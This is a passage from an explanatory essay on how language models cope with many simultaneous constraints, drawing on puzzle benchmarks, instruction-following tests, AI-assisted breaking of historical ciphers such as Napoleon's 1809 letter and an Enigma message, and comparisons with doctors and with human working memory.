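In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasised that the failures began with fairly small puzzles. Claude solved fewer than 80% of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, although programs that solve the puzzle are freely available online. One of the paper's lead authors told Marcus that supplying the algorithm did not help, so the models apparently had trouble carrying out a method as well as finding one.

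One of Alex Lawsen's three main objections in his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is that the models did not have room for the longest answers. Even at five tokens per move, fifteen discs need more than 160,000 tokens, more than most models of the time could write in one answer. This is a good objection to the results for the largest puzzles, but not to those for eight discs, which need only 255 moves.

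Occasional slips don't fully explain the result for eight discs either. If a model had the same small chance of an error at every move and solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, it should solve about 64% with eight discs, which take about twice as many moves. A fall to almost nothing means something else went wrong, for example that the model lost track of its position or stopped writing out the moves.

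Lawsen also objects to how the Apple researchers scored a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers counted every answer to these versions as a failure. Lawsen is clearly right, because a fair test would have given credit for the correct response, which is to say that the puzzle is impossible.

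Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, and several wrote a correct one for fifteen discs. This shows that they knew the method, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise that a model could have memorised. In practice, it hardly matters whether a model writes out all 32,767 moves or a short program that prints them.

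Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but argues in the essay that people invented computers to do such work reliably, and that a general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. This standard is stricter than outperforming people, since a model could beat every human contestant and still fail it.

Results from later models suggest that the original collapse reflected a limit of early-2025 models. Blocksworld was another of Apple's four puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the Blocksworld tasks described in the section on planning. In the same test, GPT-5's long lift plan had more steps than the 1,023 moves required for the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs.

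## Following many written instructions at once

Written instructions to a language model usually interact much less than the constraints in a Sudoku, where a digit in one corner can rule out digits on the far side of the grid. A manager might ask for a summary in three paragraphs that mentions the budget, avoids the word "synergy" and has no bullet points. Each instruction is easy, and many texts satisfy all of them, but the model must not miss any. Such lists can be long, averaging about 12 constraints in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test based on real AI applications.

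*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given one instruction at a time, included required keywords 98% of the time and left out forbidden ones 95% of the time, but kept to a specific character count only 62% of the time.

### How small failure rates multiply

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability p, and missing one makes it no more likely to miss another. Then

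probability of meeting all k constraints = p^k

| Each constraint met | All 3 met | All 12 met | All 100 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 86% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 90% |

A model meets all its constraints half the time when their number is roughly 0.69 divided by its failure rate per constraint. That gives about 14 constraints for a failure rate of 5% and 69 for a rate of 1%. A model that halves its failure rate can therefore handle about twice as many constraints.

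### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, whose prompts each contain one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types. A sample prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", avoids the letter "e", and uses no word longer than eight letters.

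Programs made all 369,753 checks, which matters because a language model can be a lenient judge. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment with ten instructions at a time in which a judge model passed 66% of the answers and a program passed 21%.

Many of Vasileva's constraints are harder than those in an ordinary request, and the models met a single one only about 71% of the time on average. The rate fell steadily as constraints accumulated:

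share of individual constraints met = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Vasileva fitted this formula to results from prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve constraints to within 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, the models met 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. With eleven, they met all of them in less than 2% of cases.

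The table shows the share of individual constraints that each of five of the models met. The last column shows the smallest number of constraints at which the model met all of them less than half the time.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Complete success below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | at 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | at 6 |
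| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | at 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | at 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | at 2 |

Each added constraint was another chance to fail, and it also made the others harder to meet. If GPT-5.5 had kept its 98.4% rate per constraint, it would have met all seven constraints 89% of the time. Instead, its rate per constraint fell to 83.8%, so it met all seven less than half the time.

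Part of that drop may come from the test's limit on output. Most models could write only 4,096 tokens, and some used them up on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, also found that reasoning helps but makes outputs longer. Reasoning raised the complete-success rate of one open model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6%, but answers with reasoning averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Vasileva's conclusion that models become unreliable beyond five or six constraints therefore applies to short outputs, and the limit may not be fixed.

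### Structural and lexical constraints

Structural constraints set the size or layout of a text, such as an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Lexical constraints concern particular words or letters. Each added constraint lowered the success rate on structural constraints by about 7.3% of its original value, and on lexical constraints by about 3.6%.

Across all prompts, the models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but met the paragraph requirement only 40% of the time. The text would probably not have contained the forbidden word anyway, but the model has to keep track of a paragraph or word count until the end, and a late addition can make the count wrong.

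Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, so a text of 48 words instead of 50 scored 96%. As more constraints were added, compliance tended to fall most for those with many near misses. Vasileva concludes that models understand these instructions but fail to maintain them throughout the text. That is plausible, but a constraint's difficulty on its own predicted the decline almost as well (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57 in absolute value), so the data can't clearly separate the two explanations.

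Programs used to grade answers can also miss failures. When a prompt required a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the answers that passed contained empty blocks.

### How independent the failures are

Vasileva tested whether constraints fail together by calculating correlations for 601 pairs. A correlation of 0 means that failing one constraint makes failing the other no more likely, and 1 means they always fail together. The average was only 0.067. A few pairs reached about 0.5 because both constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks both an exact sentence count and an instruction that the sentences' first letters spell a five-letter word.

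These averages don't show that some failures cluster in the same prompts. In prompts with five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of the individual constraints. If its failures were independent, it would have met all five in about 33% of prompts, but it did so in at least half. Refusals are one likely cause for some models, since a refusal breaks many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed.

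Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations of four to ten turns, where users added constraints along the way. Across 14 models, the average rate of complete success was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. If each constraint had failed independently at the single-constraint rate, success with three would have been only about 4%, although part of the gap between 4% and 12.5% comes from averaging strong and weak models. The formula p^k is therefore a useful approximation, but it often underestimates success. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these conversations. Models met early instructions as often as recent ones, so forgetting was not the main problem.

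Vasileva's test also favours constraints that are independent of each other, because a program discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. This screening, which real users don't apply to their instructions, removed about 32% of the candidates with four constraints and 98% of those with twelve.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, randomly combined up to 20 of 22 instructions without screening them. The share that models followed fell from about 96% for a single instruction to between 20% and 60% for twenty. Much of this drop was unavoidable, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other. The instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, conflicts with nine others. In one case with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini answered in JSON and thereby broke four of the other seven. But roughly a tenth of the compatible pairs also failed together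 more often than their separate rates would predict. For example, one model never managed to both write exactly five bullet points and include a section headed "Assumptions".

### What checking and revising can change

When constraints are compatible and a model's failures on them are almost independent, the model has to miss each one less often to meet them all together. Selecting or arranging the constraints cleverly does not make this easier. In Vasileva's test, the order of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking three models to plan before writing did not help consistently.

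Checking a draft can help because it raises the chance of meeting each constraint. Suppose a model meets each of twelve constraints 95% of the time, and a second pass fixes half of the misses without causing new ones. The rate for each constraint rises to 97.5%, and the chance of meeting all twelve rises from 54% to 74%.

The measured gains were smaller. When models checked and revised their own answers, the rate of complete success rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that miscounts words while writing may also miscount them while checking.

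Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in five = 1 − (1 − p)^5

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time. In the test, the largest gains from repeated attempts were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have produced. The models tended to fail on the same prompts every time. With either self-correction or repeated attempts, the models could handle only one or two more constraints before their success rate fell below half.

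A separate program that counts words and reports any broken rules would probably help more, since it would not repeat the model's mistakes. On the pencil puzzles in the previous section, GPT-5.2's score more than doubled when it could make one move at a time and use a program to find out which rule it had broken.

To handle conflicting instructions, Anand and Chattaraj had a model rewrite the list once, grouping related instructions and stating which should take priority. In sets of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate of following instructions by 11 percentage points, but made no clear difference to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

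### From twelve instructions to five thousand

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler kind of instruction. In its test, IFScale, models write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. With 500 words, the best of 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9%. OpenAI's o3 included 97.8% of 250 words but only 62.8% of 500. Most errors were omissions, and the models were especially likely to miss words late in the list when it had 150 to 200 words.

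Newer models have made the original test too easy. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated it in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). Current models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list to thousands. GPT-5.5 did best, including about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro little more than half of 2,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it often used its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the limit is probably higher now.

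These scores are the share of required words included, not the chance of including them all. At a score of 99%, a report is missing an average of 50 out of 5,000 required words.

GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words from a list of 5,000 but met only 53% of the constraints in prompts that had twelve. The kind of instruction probably explains most of this gap. A model can go through a list and write each word into a sentence, and nothing it writes later undoes that, whereas meeting an exact word count depends on the whole text. A claim that a model can follow six instructions, or 2,000, therefore means little without a description of the instructions.

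The limit can vary even for a single kind of instruction. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

### No human baseline, and little search

None of these studies tested people on the same tasks, so they don't show whether models follow long lists of instructions better than people do. Vasileva notes that five or six constraints is close to common estimates of human working memory, but a person can keep the list in view, use a word counter and revise. A careful writer given an hour for a short text might well meet all twelve constraints. A report with 5,000 required words would probably take the same person days, so GPT-5.5 would almost certainly be faster. A fair comparison would give people and models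 the same prompts and report the results at several time limits.

The tests also provide little evidence of how well models search for solutions. A writer can usually add a missing keyword to an ordinary text without breaking the other requirements, whereas in random 3-SAT, the yes-or-no problem from the first section, changing a variable to repair one clause may break other clauses that contain the same variable. GPT-5.5's failures in Vasileva's test are therefore mostly lapses in reliability, while its failure to find a feasible university timetable in 20 of 21 cases probably had more to do with search.

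Following instructions becomes a search problem when few of the possible texts satisfy them all. For example, a text with six sentences of at least ten words each cannot fit into 50 words. If the text must be exactly 60 words long, every sentence must have exactly ten, so the writer cannot lengthen one without making another too short. If it must be 100 words long, the writer can distribute the other 40 words freely among the sentences.

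## Ciphers and medical cases: answers that must fit a large body of evidence

A coded letter or a medical case generally has one correct answer, which someone has to find from a body of evidence, while many different texts can usually satisfy a list of writing instructions. Ciphers and medical cases are therefore a natural test of one part of the claim, that models do best when they have a great deal of relevant data.

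### Why a longer message is easier to break

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same list of replacements, called the key, throughout the message. Suppose an English message begins with the word XQQ, which could be "all", "see", "odd", "ebb" or "too". If the next word is QXVV, the first can't be "see" or "too", because no four-letter English word that starts with "es" or "ot" ends in a double letter. "All lass", "ebb bell" and "odd doll" all fit, but only "odd doll" makes much sense.

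The pattern of repeated letters is a hard constraint, which rules out every answer that breaks it. The requirement to make sense is a soft constraint, which only makes some answers less likely than others. (In a timetable, a soft constraint is a preference. Here it is a piece of evidence.)

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949 how much text it takes to settle the key. The alphabet has 26! possible orders, about 4 × 10^26, which amounts to 88 bits. One bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities, so it would take 88 halvings to get down to a single key. A letter chosen at random carries 4.7 bits of information, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English, and it is what allows a codebreaker to reject wrong keys. Shannon called the length at which normally only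 one key survives the unicity distance:

unicity distance = bits in the key / redundancy per letter = 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Each letter of the message cuts the number of keys that still give plausible English by a factor of about nine. On average, about 10^17 keys remain after 10 letters, 22 million after 20 and fewer than one wrong key after 28. Many of these keys differ only in how they encode letters that the message doesn't contain.

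More text makes a cipher easier to break because the true key fits all of it, provided the copy is accurate. Adding clauses to a random 3-SAT formula, by contrast, eventually rules out every solution.

A French ambassador's letter of 1574 contained a coded paragraph that may have been too short to solve by analysis. In February 2026, before the recent wave of AI solutions, Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher after finding a letter from 1578 with the decoded text in the margin, according to Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026).

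The unicity distance does not measure how hard it is to find the key. Many historical ciphers are homophonic, meaning that each common letter has several signs, so counting signs no longer reveals which one is E. One encrypted letter from the Thirty Years' War uses up to eight signs for E. According to Hiru News, researchers worked on it with conventional codebreaking software, alternating between the program's suggestions and a specialist's knowledge of old German.

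### Napoleon's letter to Marmont

In autumn 2026, people with little or no training in codebreaking used general-purpose language models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps a standard list of unsolved ciphers on the website Cryptiana. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), he said that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on it since mid-September. His list is better evidence than any single success because he compiled it beforehand, while individual announcements come only from people whose attempts worked.

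The change was abrupt. In February, Tomokiyo had posted a puzzle on Cryptiana (2026) that is solved by factoring a long number into primes and reading the exponents (5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1) as positions in the alphabet, which spell "enigma". He remarked that AI had failed at this simple task, without naming the system. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, most of them in simple substitution ciphers, and the models could solve selected typical examples.

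The best-documented new solution is of a letter from March 1809. Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène to tell General Marmont, who was cut off in Dalmatia, the positions of all the French and allied armies. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) explains how GPT-6 Astra deciphered the letter in about six hours. Carter Church is an AI engineer who had never broken a cipher before.

The letter has 1,300 coded units and 155 different signs. The historian Daniel Tant had already published the values of 33 signs, which account for 435 of the units. A French army journal had printed a photograph of the coded text in 1969, and the issue was online, but another solver wrote in his latest notes that he had nothing to work on because he could not find the text.

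GPT-6 Astra started from that photograph. It cut the image into rows, read the signs and decided which of 175 provisional shapes were variants of the same sign. It then searched for the unknown values by simulated annealing, the method many AtCoder contestants use. The search program scored each trial solution by how closely its sequences of three, four and five letters matched those in books by Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont himself.

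Some signs made no sense in otherwise good French, whichever letter the program tried. The model tested whether these signs stood for whole words, and found that 29 of them did, including "de", "vous" and "général". It kept a proposed reading only if it improved the French everywhere the sign occurred.

As in the programming contests, the model designed the search and a conventional program did the fitting, but here the model also had to read handwriting and recognise old French. These skills often belong to different specialists, and some people see such breadth of knowledge as a sign of superintelligence.

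There is good reason to trust the reading as a whole, because the letter is much longer than it needs to be to determine the key. If each of 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, specifying the key would take about 730 bits. Assuming that French is about as redundant as English, some 230 signs of text would be enough to determine it, and the letter is more than five times as long. Some signs stand for whole words, which raises the required length somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion. Church told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that matched the history.

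The coherence is stronger evidence than the match in subject matter, because Napoleon's order to Eugène survives and describes what the letter should contain. IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026) reports that Church also re-ran the analysis without the reference texts related to Napoleon and Marmont, to test whether the model was reproducing existing material. Signs that occur only once or twice have few constraints on them, so a particular name or number could still be wrong even if the rest is right.

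### An Enigma message that specialists could not break

Few people had worked seriously on the letter to Marmont. Church points out that historians have more important problems to solve, and thinks the task might have taken weeks by hand. A German army message of 10 July 1941, known as MVUEH after its first group of letters, is a better test because specialists had tried to break it for years.

The Enigma machine used rotating wheels and a plugboard, so that the substitution changed with every letter. The army version had about 10^23 possible settings, or 76 bits. If German is as redundant as English, then by Shannon's formula about 24 letters should be enough to identify the right setting. The message MVUEH has 82 letters.

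Frode Weierud, a specialist in Enigma messages, explains in *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) why the message may have gone unbroken for so long. The transcription contained several errors, and each wrong letter in effect adds a false constraint that the correct key does not satisfy. The slowest wheel also moved partway through the message, which is rare and complicates an attack. *German Army Enigma Messages*, on his Crypto Cellar Research website, attributes other failures from 2003 and 2004 to unhelpful wording, awkward plug connections and, for some messages, too little text.

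Carter Leffen, who is not a cryptographer, asked GPT-6 Astra only to see whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on the site. The model picked MVUEH as the most promising and guessed that its text resembled that of the next message in the log, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. It took the repeated place name "Rosenow Rosenow" from that message as a crib, which is a guessed piece of text.

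The model then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the wartime machine for testing cribs. A Bombe works by constraint propagation. It assumes a wheel position and one plug connection, and the crib then implies further connections. If these contradict one another, the assumption was wrong. Nearly all positions fail quickly, so the program needs to examine only the few that remain.

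The recovered message is a request for a route of march and an immediate reply by radio. Its text is almost identical to the 2017 message, but its settings are completely different. According to *MVUEH*, the solvers' account of the two-day investigation, the key also explains the message's separate header. Weierud confirmed the solution and wrote that the model had found it "entirely on its own".

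This is the strongest evidence among the ciphers that a model can outdo specialists who have the relevant data. The crucial clue had been available to them for nine years, and they had tried the key of the 2017 message on MVUEH without success. It isn't clear how much time anyone spent on MVUEH after that, so an expert with the same idea and a few free days might also have solved it.

Another break followed within a week. In a comment on a post by Schneier (2026), *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, Weierud reported that Claude Opus 5 had helped solve a 63-letter message, this time with a common signature as the crib.

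Historical knowledge also helped with a German radio message from the First World War. Its cipher, ADFGVX, replaces each letter with a pair drawn from A, D, F, G, V and X. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) mentions a published list of known keys. *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the model used a historical keyword and then matched the message's contents to naval records from 1918. Limiting the search to keywords used for other messages greatly reduces the number of candidates.

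### A key printed in the same book

Some ciphers need hardly any search once the solver has the right idea. Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish writer, ended a 1653 book with two lines of 32 numbers each. People failed to solve them with frequency analysis and various kinds of substitution, and a journal published the puzzle as an open problem in 1899. Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that the model solved it in 44 minutes.

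The numbers follow 32 short petitions. The model found that Urquhart stressed the number 32, that the accompanying poem promises readers their "own heart's wishes", and that many of the petitions end with a wish. It tried using each number to pick a word from the petition in the same position. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II, with one line for each row of numbers.

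Such a rule leaves almost no key to adjust, so 64 letters of rhyming English are very unlikely to come out by accident. A solver who is free to adjust the rule, however, can make many ciphers appear to yield something. In *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, Láng proposes classifying ciphers by how well one can confirm a claimed solution, instead of by how they work.

The model's solution to a longer Urquhart cipher, with 285 numbers, needs more adjustment. It uses one page of another book for each number. Nine letters remain unreadable, and of the 275 positions with a readable letter, 44 are off by one to three words. Allowing a solver to look up to three words either way gives seven words to choose from, which cancels 2.8 of the 3.2 bits of evidence from that letter. But the other 231 positions fit exactly, far more than chance could explain.

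The solution also assumes that the page numbering shifts by one after the 158th number. A pseudonymous reader of Schneier on Security (2026) objected that a complete copy in Glasgow has continuous page numbers around that point, so a missing or duplicated page can't explain the shift. An error by Urquhart could explain it, but someone should repeat the decoding from the original pages.

Jaff asked the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers, and steered it away from the hardest ones, such as the last unsolved part of Kryptos, a coded sculpture at CIA headquarters. No other frontier model had produced a verified solution for him in months of attempts. He thinks the solution required persistence more than extraordinary codebreaking. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, similarly describes AI as good at work that involves a lot of searching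 and testing.

These cases show that models can now solve problems that people had left unsolved, sometimes after serious attempts. None included a timed comparison in which experts received the same material as the model, so they do not show that the models' advantage grows with the amount of data. Tomokiyo told The Straits Times that some ciphers on his list may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI. Shannon's formula predicts this difficulty for any codebreaker, human or machine.

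### Symptoms as soft constraints

Diagnosis also means finding the explanation that fits the evidence, but most of the constraints are soft. A patient with pneumonia may have no fever, and a patient with a fever usually has something else. Each finding shifts the probabilities, and the usual way to calculate the shift is

new odds = old odds × how many times more common the finding is with the disease than without it

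Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, which makes the odds 1 to 999. Five independent findings are each five times as common in patients who have the disease as in patients who don't.

| Findings | Odds | Probability of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 125 to 999 | 11% |
| 4 | 625 to 999 | 38% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 999 | 76% |

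No single finding comes close to confirming the disease, but together the five make it likely. A sixth finding that is five times as common in people without the disease as in people with it would bring the probability back to 38%. The probability would also fall to 38% if two of the five findings turned out to be the same fact, such as a high temperature and hot skin.

Each of these findings provides 2.3 bits of evidence, and it takes about 10 bits to raise a one-in-a-thousand disease to even odds. The letter to Marmont contains thousands of bits of evidence, far more than are needed to find its key. A patient's record may contain barely enough for a diagnosis, and some of it will be irrelevant or wrong. Two competent doctors can therefore disagree about a case, and a good diagnosis often depends on choosing a test that distinguishes between the remaining possibilities.

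### Comparisons with doctors

Microsoft tested that choice in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system began with a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, each at a price. Another model had the case file and revealed only what they asked for.

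Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 to simulate a panel of doctors, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% when it could spend more on tests. The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, averaged 20% and spent more on tests than the system did when it scored 80%.

Such a large gap is hard to dismiss, but the conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists, and they could not consult colleagues or use search engines or other references. In practice, a generalist would look things up and send many of these patients to a specialist. The study therefore compares a system trained on most of the medical literature with doctors working from memory.

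The choice of cases also matters, because the journal selects unusual and instructive ones, and none involved a healthy person with a harmless complaint. In the example above, a disease with prior odds of 1 to 999 needed five findings to become likely. If it accounted for one in ten of the published cases, two findings would be enough, giving odds of 25 to 9, or a probability of 74%. A system that favours rare diseases can do well on such a collection and still order needless tests for ordinary patients.

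The published cases could also have been in the models' training data. The doctors worked on 56 of the most recent ones, and the system did similarly well on these, so memorization probably doesn't explain much of the gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using cases that had never been public. In that study, 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases, and all could use their normal references. Doctors who also had GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only references.

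*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) includes a more realistic comparison, based on the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors diagnosed the patients from the same notes, and other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. From the brief notes taken on arrival, the model gave the right or a very close diagnosis in about 67% of cases, and the two doctors did so in 55% and 50%. From the much fuller records available at admission to hospital, the model did so in 82% of cases, and the doctors in 79% and 70%.

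This comes close to testing the claim about data, and the result suggests the opposite. All scores improved with more information, but the model's lead shrank from 12–17 points to 3–12. With 76 patients, the narrowing could be due to chance, and a lead has less room to grow as scores approach 100%. But the model's lead was clearest when there was the least evidence, perhaps because broad knowledge of which illnesses are common matters most then. o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better at both stages.

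In all these tests, someone else had already written up the patient's case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much depends on that step. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong. Language models that received the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who talked to the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group who used whatever sources they normally would. Many of those who talked to the models left out details the model needed or did not act on a correct suggestion. The models, which included GPT-4o, were already old when the paper came out.

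A system that asks its own questions can avoid part of this loss. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), 100 real patients chatted with Google's AMIE before seeing a doctor. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and graders who did not know who wrote each list rated AMIE's about as highly as the doctors'. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could also examine the patients, whereas AMIE had only what the patients typed.

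## How people and models differ in handling many constraints

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, while a language model can refer back to any part of a long prompt. This might explain why models sometimes beat people at problems with many constraints. But people also use paper, reference books and computers, and a model that has every constraint in its prompt may still fail to apply them all.

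### How much people can hold and relate

Working memory holds the information that a person is actively using. In 1956, George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argues that the real limit averages about four, and that people reach seven by using tricks. For example, someone might recall eight items by silently repeating five of them while attending to the other three. Cowan therefore relies on experiments that block such tricks, for instance by having participants keep repeating one word while they memorise a list.

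The limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items strongly linked in long-term memory. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs", which has twelve letters but only four chunks for someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan also lists seven views that compete with the limit of four, including that the real limit is on time rather than number, and that different kinds of material have separate limits.

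Solving a constraint problem also means working out how items affect one another. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* with 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading statistical graphs. Participants saw bar graphs of made-up data and completed sentences describing the graphs. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing.

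Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed eight bars, a four-way one 16 and a five-way one 32. To control for the amount of material, the researchers compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems, which also have 16 bars in total. Participants were still significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back", according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

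This limit applies to unaided thought, and working on paper removes most of it. A person can calculate a five-way interaction by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs, then subtracting the 16 results in pairs, and continuing until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions, but each involves only two numbers.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independently varying things that a person or model must consider together in one reasoning step. A problem can have hundreds of constraints and still have low relational complexity. Most constraints in a job-shop schedule, for example, concern only two operations, so someone with enough time can deal with them one by one. But in the crew-assignment problem, a change to one worker's hours may require changes to everyone else's.

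### Diagrams, notes and expertise

Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, measured how much a good diagram helps with a small constraint problem. One of their problems has two rules: Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta (or both), and Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia (or both). Each person is either in the named city or not, which gives eight possibilities, and five of them satisfy the rules. The participant has to work out what follows from the rules, which is that Julia is in Atlanta or Raphael and Paul are both in their cities (or both).

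The participants were 48 Princeton students with no training in logic. Those who read such problems in words drew a correct conclusion 46% of the time and took an average of 135 seconds. Others saw a diagram in which they had to imagine completing a path by fitting shapes that represented people into slots that represented cities. They were correct 74% of the time and took an average of 99 seconds. An earlier experiment used diagrams with an abstract symbol for "or", and students did no better with them (28%) than with words (32%). A diagram seems to help when it shows the alternatives, so that people don't have to keep them in mind.

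In some of the problems, each rule included the words "but not both". This extra constraint leaves fewer possibilities to consider, and students solved 76% of these problems, compared with 45% of the others. More constraints can therefore make a problem easier for people as well as for solvers.

Experts get around the limit by making their chunks larger. Cowan cites research that found expert chess players remember about as many chunks as other players, but each chunk contains more of the position. Chase and Ericsson (1979) trained one person to increase his digit span, the longest series of digits he could repeat, from seven to 38 in about six months and to 70 a year later. One technique is to turn digits into something familiar, such as reading 3526 as a race time of 35 minutes and 26 seconds.

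Notes and chunks still take time to make, and people under pressure may skip them. Halford warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves out some factors. In a scheduling problem, this would produce a timetable that looks complete but breaks a forgotten rule.

### What models can look up, and how they go wrong

Most language models process each word by taking a weighted average over their internal representations of all the words before it, a mechanism called attention. Oh and Linzen (2026) explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that these representations do not fade with distance, and that the available text can run to tens of thousands or even millions of words. When a passage occurs twice, a model can predict the words of the second copy with near certainty, which human readers cannot do. Models also bring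 more knowledge to a problem than people do. Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion words, at least 150,000 times as many as a typical English-speaking child has encountered by age 12.

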